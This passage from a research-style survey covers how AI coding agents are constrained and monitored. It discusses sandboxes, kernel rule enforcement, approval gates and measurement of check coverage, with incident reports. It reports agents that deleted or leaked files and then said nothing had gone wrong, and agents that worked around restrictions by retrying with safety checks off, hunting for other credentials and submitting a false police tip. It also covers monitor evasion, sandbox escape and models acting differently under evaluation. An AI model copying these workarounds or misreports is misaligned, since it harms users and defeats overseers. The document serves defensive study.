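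All 12 agents completed fewer tasks under the strict policy and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. The additional failures were mostly timeouts and wrong solutions, as agents kept working after the system had blocked an action.

Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something that the strict policy forbids. An agent that had previously solved all seven would lose 7.9 points on them. The benchmark also gives agents administrator rights by default, and many of its tasks rely on them. Removing only those rights lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 15.3 points, compared with 18 under the full strict policy. An agent that already runs without administrator rights would probably lose less from the other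 restrictions.

Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the policy, so the agents had to infer each limit from an ordinary error message. Progent and the Passport return a reason with each refusal, which might save an agent some failed attempts, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test refusals with explanations.

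## Enforcement in the operating system and in external gates

The limits that Davidovich and colleagues tested applied to actions that command gates and policy engines do not check. Any program that opens a file or a network connection has to go through the operating system's kernel, even if a build script started it several steps after the agent's command.

### How a sandbox limits every program

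Codex and Claude Code build their sandboxes from existing operating-system features. On macOS they use Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing framework. On Linux they use bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the computer, in which some directories are read-only and the usual network connection is missing.

Anthropic's documentation describes how this works for shell commands in Claude Code. On Linux, a sandboxed build would run as follows:

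1. Claude Code starts the shell inside the sandbox.
2. The shell starts npm, npm starts the build script, and the script starts the compiler and git. Each process inherits the limits of the one that started it.
3. If any of these processes tries to change a file outside the permitted directories, the kernel refuses.
4. The processes have no direct route to the network. They can reach only a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each requested host against a list of allowed ones.

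OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same inheritance in Codex for git, package managers and test runners.

The wording of the command does not affect the last two steps. Chen and Lin's denylists needed dozens of extra rules to stop every deletion command. A sandbox can protect a directory from all of those commands with one rule, which also covers programs installed later.

The two products have different defaults:

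| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary directories | The project, a temporary directory and directories the user has added |
| Protected files inside the project | Git's data and Codex's own settings | Claude Code's settings, Git's hooks and configuration, shell startup files |
| Network | Off | Closed until the user or a classifier approves a host, but open in the mode that bypasses permission prompts |
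| Tools outside the sandbox | MCP servers, app connectors, browser tools | MCP servers, hooks, built-in file and web tools |

The build script from the earlier example can neither commit nor push in Codex's default sandbox. In Claude Code's, it could still commit, because most of the repository's internal data stays writable. The push would have to wait for a decision on whether to allow connections to the server, unless someone had already allowed them.

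Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. Network limits matter especially in Claude Code because sandboxed commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials.

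Users can mask particular credentials or block commands from reading them. If a user masks a password, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts. A script can then log in to a service without receiving the password. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, a feature that is still experimental.

### What stays outside the sandbox

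A sandbox also leaves some actions unchecked. In Claude Code, for example, a sandbox rule against reading a file does not apply to the built-in Read tool, which follows the permission rules instead.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may also try to run it again outside. The user decides whether to allow the retry in Manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode, but the retry runs without a prompt in the mode that bypasses permissions. An allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry, so a rule that someone wrote to avoid a prompt can let the command run outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off.

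By default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing. A setting makes it exit instead. This default is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. According to OpenAI, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce the chosen policy.

A permitted write can also do harm later. OpenAI advises users to treat build steps and package-manager hooks as sensitive, because a person or another tool may run them outside the sandbox. The sandbox limits where a program writes, but it does not control processes started outside it, even if they run files that the program wrote.

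The software behind a sandbox can have flaws too. Rashidi confirmed a vulnerability in runc, a program that runs containers (isolated environments that share the host's kernel). The flaw, since patched, let a specially made container reach the host's files. Rashidi also describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited weaknesses that researchers had deliberately put into containers. For fully unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox not enough on its own and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine.

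### Configuration, broken tools and coarse permissions

A sandbox can take some work to set up. Claude Code's sandbox needs two additional packages on Linux, and on recent versions of Ubuntu an administrator may have to change a security policy before bubblewrap can start. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment. According to OpenAI, Codex's Linux sandbox may fail inside a container that blocks the kernel features it needs.

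Some ordinary tools stop working in a sandbox. Anthropic lists Docker, which runs containers, as incompatible with the Claude Code sandbox. Most database drivers fail because they ignore the sandbox's proxy, and on macOS git cannot use SSH, a common way to connect to code servers. The suggested fix is often to exclude the affected command from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access.

These exclusions bring back the weaknesses of a command gate, because Claude Code matches them against the text of the call. Anthropic warns that a broad exclusion can let code that Claude wrote run outside the sandbox, and advises users to keep the patterns narrow. If a tool needs only one more directory or host, users can allow it and keep the tool in the sandbox.

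Even a well-configured sandbox cannot separate good and bad uses of the same resource. Suppose a build must download a library from the server where the team publishes its code. If the user allows that host, the build script can also push to it. The proxy checks the host's name but by default cannot read the encrypted request, so it cannot distinguish a download from an upload. In auto mode, Claude Code can limit an approved host to a single command, so later commands don't inherit the approval, but a build that both downloads and pushes can still do both.

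Rashidi's survey describes a related problem in its discussion of YoloFS, a proposed file system for agents. YoloFS's developers reviewed 290 public misuse reports from 13 agent frameworks and found that people routinely had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. OpenAI takes a middle course in its own use of Codex. It requires a sandbox, allows a managed list of expected network destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

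### Rules that depend on earlier events

A sandbox can block or allow all commits, but it cannot enforce "run the tests before committing", because that rule depends on what happened earlier in the session.

Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, explains that the usual kernel filters can block every connection to a port but cannot block only those from a process that has already read a private key. eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, makes such rules possible because the programs can store information between events.

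Where an eBPF program attaches determines whether it can block an operation. At some points it runs before the operation completes and can refuse it, while at others it runs afterwards and can only record what happened or respond to it. Galletta's system, BPFence, rejects any policy that requires the kernel to prevent an event it can only observe.

ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues released in June 2026, uses eBPF to enforce rules for AI agents. An agent reads the project's instructions and writes concrete rules in a small language. For the npm project, a rule could look like this:

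```
source CODER = exec "codex"

rule test-first:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if CODER unless after exec "npm" "test" exits 0
  since write "**/*.js"
  because "Commit only after npm test passes."
```

The rule ends any `git commit` that the agent starts, directly or indirectly, unless the tests have passed since the last change to a JavaScript file. Suppose the agent edits such a file and then runs the build script that commits its result:

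1. Before the session, a compiler turns the rule into a compact table and ActPlane loads it into the kernel. The agent's process receives the label `CODER`.
2. When the agent edits the file, the kernel program records that the code has changed since the last successful test.
3. The agent starts the build. The shell, npm, the script and git all inherit the label.
4. When git starts, the kernel program finds the label and no recent successful test, so it kills git.
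5. ActPlane writes the reason to a file, and a hook in the harness passes it to the model.
6. The agent can now run the tests. If they pass, the next commit goes through.

Labels also follow data. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on a process or file *x*, ActPlane updates the sets as follows:

- When process *p* starts process *q*, *L*(*q*) becomes *L*(*q*) ∪ *L*(*p*).
- When *p* reads file *f*, *L*(*p*) becomes *L*(*p*) ∪ *L*(*f*).
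- When *p* writes to *f*, *L*(*f*) becomes *L*(*f*) ∪ *L*(*p*).

Suppose a rule labels a file of passwords and forbids anything with that label from reaching the network. If one program copies a password into a temporary file and another reads that file, the second program acquires the label, and ActPlane can block its connection. A filter that examines each event separately could not link the two programs.

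This tracking is coarse because it covers whole files and processes. A program that has read a password keeps the label even if it later sends something unrelated. Labels therefore accumulate over a long session and can lead ActPlane to block harmless work.

A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the process after the operation, and "notify" allows the operation and sends the agent a message. "Kill" can prevent a commit if it ends git as it starts, but it would be too late if the process had already sent a message.

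A person or a separate agent can load rules before the session, and the working agent can add restrictions but cannot remove or weaken those rules. Zheng and colleagues offer weaker assurance for rules that the agent writes while it works, because a compromised agent could write useless ones.

ActPlane can still misclassify the operations it receives. The sample rule names git, so it does not apply to a different program that makes the same change to the repository. The kernel still receives that program's file and network operations, but someone has to write a rule that covers them.

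### How well ActPlane detected violations

An AI agent turned 607 instructions from the study of 64 projects into ActPlane rules, at an average cost of about three cents per instruction. All of the rules compiled, two of them only on a second attempt. A rule can compile and still misstate the instruction, so Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the rules worked.

They took 38 instructions from 15 projects and had a coding agent produce five traces, or records of simulated work, for each. Two followed the instruction but came close to breaking it. The other three broke it, one through a direct tool call, one through a script, and one behind a harmless-looking entry point. This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations.

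Zheng and colleagues replayed each trace under several kinds of enforcement, then let the tested agent take up to five more steps. They counted a violation as resolved only if the agent then went back to following the instruction.

| Enforcement | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant traces wrongly stopped, of 76 | Correct outcomes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model checks each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
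| Fixed text patterns check each tool call | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without reasons | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane with reasons | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for the three checks at the tool call. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. The difference came mainly from indirect violations, and the tool-call checks detected almost none of those hidden behind a harmless-looking entry point.

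That last result largely follows from the design, because the prohibited step appears in none of the tool calls. It is more informative that rules written by an agent caught most of these violations when enforced in the kernel. The size of the overall gap also depends on the mix of traces. Zheng and colleagues chose to make two-thirds of the violations indirect, and ActPlane would have a smaller advantage in a project where agents mostly break rules directly.

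ActPlane wrongly stopped 18 of the 76 compliant traces (24%), and 17 of these errors came from rules that were too broad. The traces were deliberately close to the boundary, so ordinary work would probably set off fewer false alarms.

When ActPlane gave the agent reasons, the agent corrected itself after 98% of detected violations, compared with only 31% without reasons. ActPlane detected almost as many violations without reasons as with them. Part of the difference in corrections may come from "notify" rules, which do nothing if the agent receives no message. That would also explain why the version without reasons had only one false alarm. The comparison therefore may not isolate the value of explaining a refusal.

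Zheng and colleagues gave the rule-writing agent evidence from the 28 unresolved violations and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules resolved 26 of them and raised detection to 94.7%. This shows that an agent can repair a rule after a known failure, but the 94.7% figure is not an estimate of detection on new violations because the test reused the same cases.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues built both ActPlane and the benchmark, and a language model judged the outcomes. They reviewed 50 randomly chosen judgments, along with those the judge had flagged, and agreed with all of them. Repeating the test with a different model gave a similar overall score of 77.4%. They did not test the Codex or Claude Code sandboxes, and the version of ActPlane without reasons is only a rough substitute for them. Rashidi also found that studies across the field almost never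 compare isolation and access control on a shared benchmark.

### Overhead and a second benchmark

With 32 rules, ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%. No rule fired in the measured sessions, so these figures exclude the time an agent spends responding to a refusal, including a mistaken one.

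The evidence of a benefit is weaker for ordinary coding. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 21 of the 217 tasks in OctoBench, a benchmark of instruction-following in real projects. They selected these tasks because ActPlane could enforce at least one requirement in each. Compared with runs without enforcement, scores for carrying out the user's request rose by 9.9 points, but scores for compliance with rules, which ActPlane targets most directly, rose by only 2.8 points.

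A larger test used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that require an unsafe action, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Without enforcement, the agent produced an unsafe outcome in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%.

Before the working agent started each task, a separate agent wrote the rules from the task description. The descriptions often named the dangerous action or the file it would affect, which made the rules easier to write. The result is therefore weaker evidence about accidents or instructions planted in a web page, where nobody describes the danger in advance.

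The 28 remaining outcomes included harmful messages, unsafe file contents and changes inside other services, such as uploads and database edits. ActPlane is not designed to evaluate messages or file contents. The changes inside services were coverage failures, in which the rule writer had identified the right kind of effect but the agent produced it by a route that ActPlane's kernel checks did not observe. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ActPlane would need checks specific to each service's protocol.

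ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had ended safely without it, so the rules stopped some harmless actions near the prohibited ones. This figure is not a false-alarm rate for normal office work, because all of the tasks called for something unsafe.

### Approval pauses and parallel actions

Many developers build agents with general-purpose frameworks, which let them add a pause for human approval before an important action. Suppose an agent plans to send an email, which needs approval, and issue a refund in the same step. The framework pauses the email and asks a person to approve it. If the refund goes out while the person is deciding, they can no longer prevent it by stopping the run.

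*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks for this problem in July 2026. Five can ask for approval before an action: the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all five, the pause for approval held back its own branch of the work, but a parallel action went ahead. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run.

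Khan used small scripted workflows without a language model, so the results describe the frameworks and do not depend on a model's choices. Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for the Python version of LangGraph:

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the pause, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the pause, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the pause, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

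The pause therefore works for an action placed directly behind it, but it does not stop the whole run, as a developer may expect it to. Khan argues that the frameworks' names and documentation encourage this expectation, but leaves open whether each case is a bug or a deliberate design. Stopping every parallel action would make agents slower.

To test whether models produce such plans, Khan gave three tasks to four models, with 300 runs per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, a consequential action took place during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26 and a DeepSeek model for none. The consequential action ran every time a model proposed it together with another call.

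The 18% average is weak evidence about ordinary use. Khan chose the three tasks because they were likely to trigger the problem, and the test workflow let the important action run alongside the approval pause instead of making it wait for approval. Once a model proposed the two calls together, the problem was almost certain to occur.

On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks written by other researchers, models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches with a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in nine of its 52 batches. But when Khan asked for pairs of independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs.

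Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, such as work that continued after a user cancelled it. None described an action that ran while a person was deciding on an approval. Users may not notice such actions, but the reports do not show that they happen in practice.

### An external gate for every effect

Khan proposes a separate program, SoundGate, that holds actions outside the framework. Before a tool does anything with outside consequences, it submits the action to SoundGate with an identifier for the run, an identifier for the action and a note of whether it needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

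1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If SoundGate has already released the same action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release, so an action that needs approval waits at the gate even if the framework starts parallel branches during a pause. Lookups and other harmless work can continue. Some frameworks repeat part of a step after a pause, and the duplicate check also keeps them from, for example, charging a card twice.

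With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. The gate added about a millisecond per action on τ-bench and refused no legitimate actions. Khan also proved safety properties for a mathematical model of the gate's logic and found no difference between the model's behavior and the real program's over 12 million operations. Randomized tests and model checking had earlier exposed two bugs that ordinary testing missed.

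All of these guarantees, like those of Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, depend on complete mediation. Khan states that this requires every operation with an outside effect to wait for a release. If developers enforce this only by adding code to each tool, a tool they forget can act without sending SoundGate anything.

Khan therefore also tested kernel restrictions that prevent a tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate. Under these restrictions, a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. The network restrictions do not cover shared files or communication between local processes, so Khan added separate kernel rules for those. The tests of the confined frameworks used scripted agents that needed no outside connection. A real deployment would need a component with permission to make approved payments or send approved emails.

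SoundGate does not evaluate whether an approval is wise, and it cannot take back an action it has released. It also depends on tools to identify their actions correctly. For a coding agent, developers would have to decide what counts as one action. If the shell tool submits `npm run build` as a single action and the build runs `git push`, kernel network restrictions could make the push fail. SoundGate could hold the push for separate approval only if git, or a component that handles git's connections, submitted it as its own action.

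## Reports from agents in everyday use

Most of the results so far come from tests in which researchers chose the tasks, the rules and the dangers. Agents may behave differently when they work for real users. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the score substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose changed the score substantially in the opposite direction.

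The failure rate in a test may therefore be higher than the rate in everyday work. Records of real use avoid this problem, but they include an action only if someone notices it.

### Public reports of lost and leaked files

In the paper that proposes the YoloFS file system, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

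The collection includes 158 reports of confirmed harm by an agent, 49 that demonstrate an attack, and 83 that describe a flaw without showing any harm from it. Zhong and colleagues recorded what the agent did in the 207 reports of harm or attacks. Overwriting or corrupting files accounted for 44%, deletion for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the 207, the harm reached beyond the project directory. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

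In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction to the damage, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Right after erasing a file, one agent stated that no problems had occurred. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known. The share is probably lower when unreported harm is included, because people rarely report damage they have not noticed. The 8% of cases in which the affected user never noticed are on record only because security researchers reported them.

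The researchers also looked for causes in all 290 reports. Several causes can apply to one report:

| Cause | Reports | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The policy on the harness's file tools did not apply to shell commands | 77 | Coverage |
| A filter judged the text of a command and missed its effect | 52 | Interpretation |
| The sandbox was too strict for the work, or too loose inside its limits | 41 | Varies |
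| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 | Nobody reviewed the action |
| The approval prompt did not make the effect clear | 31 | Coverage if a script hid the effect, interpretation if the reviewer could not follow a long command |
| The model followed planted instructions | 21 | An attack, whatever the check did |

These reports show that people run into the gaps even when there is no attacker. Planted instructions were described in 21 reports, so at least 137 of the 158 cases of confirmed harm had a different cause. Often the model did the wrong thing. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive, and another deleted all of the project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created.

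The reports cannot show how often any of this happens, because nobody knows how many sessions produced them. The 77 reports of unchecked shell commands are 27% of a collection that contains only problems, and some of the 77 may describe a flaw that never caused harm. Claude Code's 97 reports and Codex's 61 also do not show which product is safer, because the products have different numbers of users, who may differ in how readily they file a report.

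The reports also show that strict rules can lead people to remove protection altogether. A Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Zhong and colleagues identified an inflexible policy as a cause in 130 reports, which include policies that were too permissive as well as those that were too strict. Strict policies may help explain why a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

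Their proposed remedy, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It can also ask the user before any program reads a sensitive file, whichever command started that program. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and needed less input from the user. YoloFS only covers files, so it could hold back the files that the build script in the earlier example writes, but not the push, which goes out over the network.

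### Incidents inside Anthropic

Companies that run agents can record incidents that never become public complaints. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agent misbehavior and published three examples in March 2026, when it explained why it had built auto mode. In August it described three more actions, which auto mode had stopped.

| Action | Outcome | Did it reach a check? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction | Happened | Not stated |
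| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster | Happened | Not stated |
| Attempted to change a production database through migrations | Attempted; result not stated | Not stated |
| Tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed | Stopped | Yes, the classifier |
| Tried to end processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs | Stopped | Yes, the classifier |
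| Chose a role with full control of a cloud account when asked to set up read-only access to billing | Stopped | Yes, the classifier |

The three stopped actions show that the classifier can catch serious mistakes outside planned tests. Anthropic reports that in each case Claude then found a safer way to proceed or checked with the user. But a list of stopped actions can include only actions that the classifier checked, so it doesn't show how many actions went unchecked.

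The reports of the three earlier incidents omit which permission mode the agent was in and whether a person approved the action. If a person approved the branch deletion, the mistake was that person's decision. If an allow rule permitted it, the rule was too broad, and a better reviewer would not have helped.

Anthropic also adapted five examples from the log to explain what auto mode should block, and said that all five would reach the classifier. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel a job and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. In another, a deployment fails a safety check and the agent retries with the check turned off. These examples describe intended behavior, not test results. When Ji and colleagues tested similar requests to cancel jobs and delete branches, the classifier let through most of the dangerous actions it judged.

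In a third example, an agent gets a login error and starts searching settings and configuration files for other credentials. Auto mode runs read-only file searches without the classifier, so part of this search could go unchecked. The classifier might not be used until the agent tried to use a credential it had found.

Several of these incidents began when an upload, a login or a deployment check failed and the agent looked for another way to finish the task. The agent loop makes this kind of accident more likely.

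### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes the same behavior. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required an access token or a fee, and got past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and notified each agency.

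The most detailed public account is ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One of the pages was on the Philadelphia Police Department's site on unsolved murders, and the model used the form there to submit an invented sighting near the scene.

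According to ABC News, the model's instructions banned logins, purchases, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general. The weakness of a denylist is that it can miss what its writers did not think of, in this case a false witness statement. An instruction that allowed the model only to read pages would have prohibited submitting one, although the model would still have had to obey it.

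The model sent the tip on July 18. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators. The department did not know about it until Anthropic got in touch, so in this case the lack of a complaint for 81 days was not evidence that nothing had happened. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This closes the route completely, without relying on anyone to judge each web request correctly. It also makes some evaluations less realistic, because they can no longer use live websites.

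Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an earlier safeguard with a narrower purpose, a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Even if it had been running in July, it might not have stopped the false tip, because a model whose task is to use web pages is expected to have access to them.

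Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside the company's sandbox tools, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources. They did find sandboxes that people had misconfigured. Models had made use of these mistakes but had not compromised any outside system.

These incidents happened in evaluations and internal use, and many involved web tools, which the permission rules for shell commands do not cover. They are therefore weak evidence about how often a coding agent gets around a command gate, but better evidence that models sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to the task without being told to.

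### Rates from recorded sessions

Calculating a rate requires a known set of sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic came closer to this when it compared real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had agreed to let their data be used for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

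In total, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval. The figures are consistent with that, but they are shares of *flagged* sessions. If *f* is the share of all sessions in a mode that the pipeline flags, and *h* is the share of flagged sessions with serious harm, then the share of all sessions with serious harm that the pipeline caught is *f* × *h*. Anthropic published *h* for each mode but not *f*. Suppose the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions:

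| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged (assumed) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged, with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

Auto mode would have the higher rate if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline flagged sessions for attempts that the classifier had blocked. Such sessions would add to the auto mode total without containing any harm. If the pipeline flagged both modes equally often, the comparison would favor auto mode, as Anthropic concludes. In either case, the count leaves out harm in sessions that the pipeline did not flag.

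The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, perhaps for less sensitive work. But auto mode sessions may run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. People also did not review every action in sessions with manual approval. Many users had allow rules broad enough to let nearly any code run without a prompt, so some of the harm counted in the 6.3% may have occurred without review.

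The grading also adds some uncertainty, because Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders and doesn't give the number of sessions, which is needed to calculate a margin of error. The study with 1,053 testers is stronger evidence on the narrower question of whether the classifier or a person is better at recognizing a dangerous command, because both judged the same commands.

At Gusto, a software company and Anthropic customer, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure shows that blocks are fairly common, but it does not separate correct blocks from false alarms.

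For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the research organization Transluce used a language model to grade about 8,600 real coding sessions. The sessions came from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work, and were not selected by whether someone had flagged them. One of the behaviors they looked for was "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main branch or disabling tests. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

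The grader found severe monitor evasion in about 95 of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions (1.9%). The rate was 0.0% in 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions. The sessions came from different users, projects and models, so Zhang warns against using the data to compare models. The difference between the two collections is a reason not to apply the 1.9% to coding agents in general.

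## How to measure what a check intercepts

Anthropic's and Transluce's session data count sessions that contained harm. They don't show how much of the agents' activity passed through a check, which is what interception coverage measures:

*coverage* = relevant effects whose route passes through the check ÷ all relevant effects

Most of the work in calculating the share of effects that a check intercepts is choosing what to count and finding a record of the effects that never reached the check.

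### One build, four coverage figures

In the earlier example of a build script that also publishes code, the command gate checks only the text `npm run build`. Its coverage of this single event depends on the unit:

| Unit | What there was to check | What the gate checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | One request | The request | 100% |
| Programs started, leaving out shells | npm, the compiler, git twice | npm | 25% |
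| Effects | Output files, a commit, published code | None | 0% |
| Kinds of route open to the agent | Direct command, script, file edit | Direct commands | 33% |

All four figures are correct. The 100% figure shows that the harness did not skip the gate when the agent made its request. A team that wants to keep unfinished code off its server needs the figure for effects. Counting kinds of route helps designers find gaps before anyone uses a product, but it doesn't measure how often agents take each route.

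Metrics with similar names can count different things. Tallam proposes mediation coverage, which is the share of seven points in an agent's operation at which a system can intervene. A harness that can intervene at only one of these points, just before an action takes effect, scores one in seven even if it holds every action there.

*guardscope* (2026) comes closer to measuring interception coverage, because it records which executed actions a deployed control evaluates. Its workload has 15 actions on four paths, including tool calls and direct network connections. A program replays them through a real agent harness without a language model, so controls can be compared fairly on identical actions. But the percentage of actions a control evaluates depends on how many the designers put on each path, and real agents may use the paths in very different proportions.

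Block rates also depend on the denominator. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) tested automatically written Cedar policies on a medical agent and counted only runs in which the agent tried to write something. This is reasonable because many of the tasks only look up records and give the policies nothing to block. The resulting rate does not apply to rules that an agent can break in conversation alone, because Cedar cannot block those violations.

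### Weighting by harm

The build's three effects differ in seriousness. *Ajar* weights tool calls by whether someone can undo them and how far their effects reach. A reversible action that affects only the user has a weight of 1, and an irreversible one that affects other people or money has a weight of 27. On that scale, the output files and the local commit might each count as 1 and the push as 27.

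A check on network connections would intercept only the push, which is one of the three effects but accounts for 93% (27/29) of the harm. A check on commits would also intercept one effect, but that effect accounts for only 3% of the harm.

Weighting makes a large difference in *Ajar*'s results. *Ajar* measures a defense's decisions rather than its coverage, by presenting it with calls that a task does not need and counting how many it would allow. Claude Code's auto mode allowed 54% of these calls with equal weighting and 30% when weighted by harm, so it was stricter about the more harmful ones. Neither figure is a miss rate for dangerous actions, because many of the unneeded calls are as harmless as checking a bank balance, and auto mode is not designed to block those.

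Auto mode was the most permissive of the five defenses under all six sets of weights that *Ajar* tried, though the ranking of the other four changed. It also refused the fewest legitimate calls, at most 8 of 316, compared with 17 to 127 for the others in their standard configurations. Because the weights are a matter of judgment, a weighted figure is easier to interpret next to the unweighted one.

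### Where the denominator comes from

A gate's log contains only the actions that the gate received, so coverage calculated from it is always 100%.

The harness's record of tool calls is broader. Ji and colleagues used it to find the file edits that skipped auto mode's classifier. But the record does not reliably show what an approved command went on to do, and it can be incomplete. *Hearsay* (2026) compared harness records with outside evidence and found that 33 of 395 would mislead a reader, in many cases because a tool call was missing. SWE-agent alone produced 31 of the 33, so the overall rate of 8% is a poor guide to other harnesses.

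To count what happens after a command starts, researchers need a recorder outside the agent's software. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe one that uses eBPF, as ActPlane does, but only to observe. For the build, it would work as follows:

1. A probe on the encryption library copies the model's decrypted reply, which contains the request to run `npm run build`.
2. Probes in the kernel record each new program and selected system calls, such as those that open a file or connect to a server. A filter keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants.
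3. AgentSight links these events to the model's reply by process ancestry, by timing (within 100 to 500 milliseconds) and by matching details such as file names.
4. The trace then includes git and its connection to the server, neither of which reached the gate.

AgentSight slowed three development tasks by an average of 2.9%, with three runs of each task.

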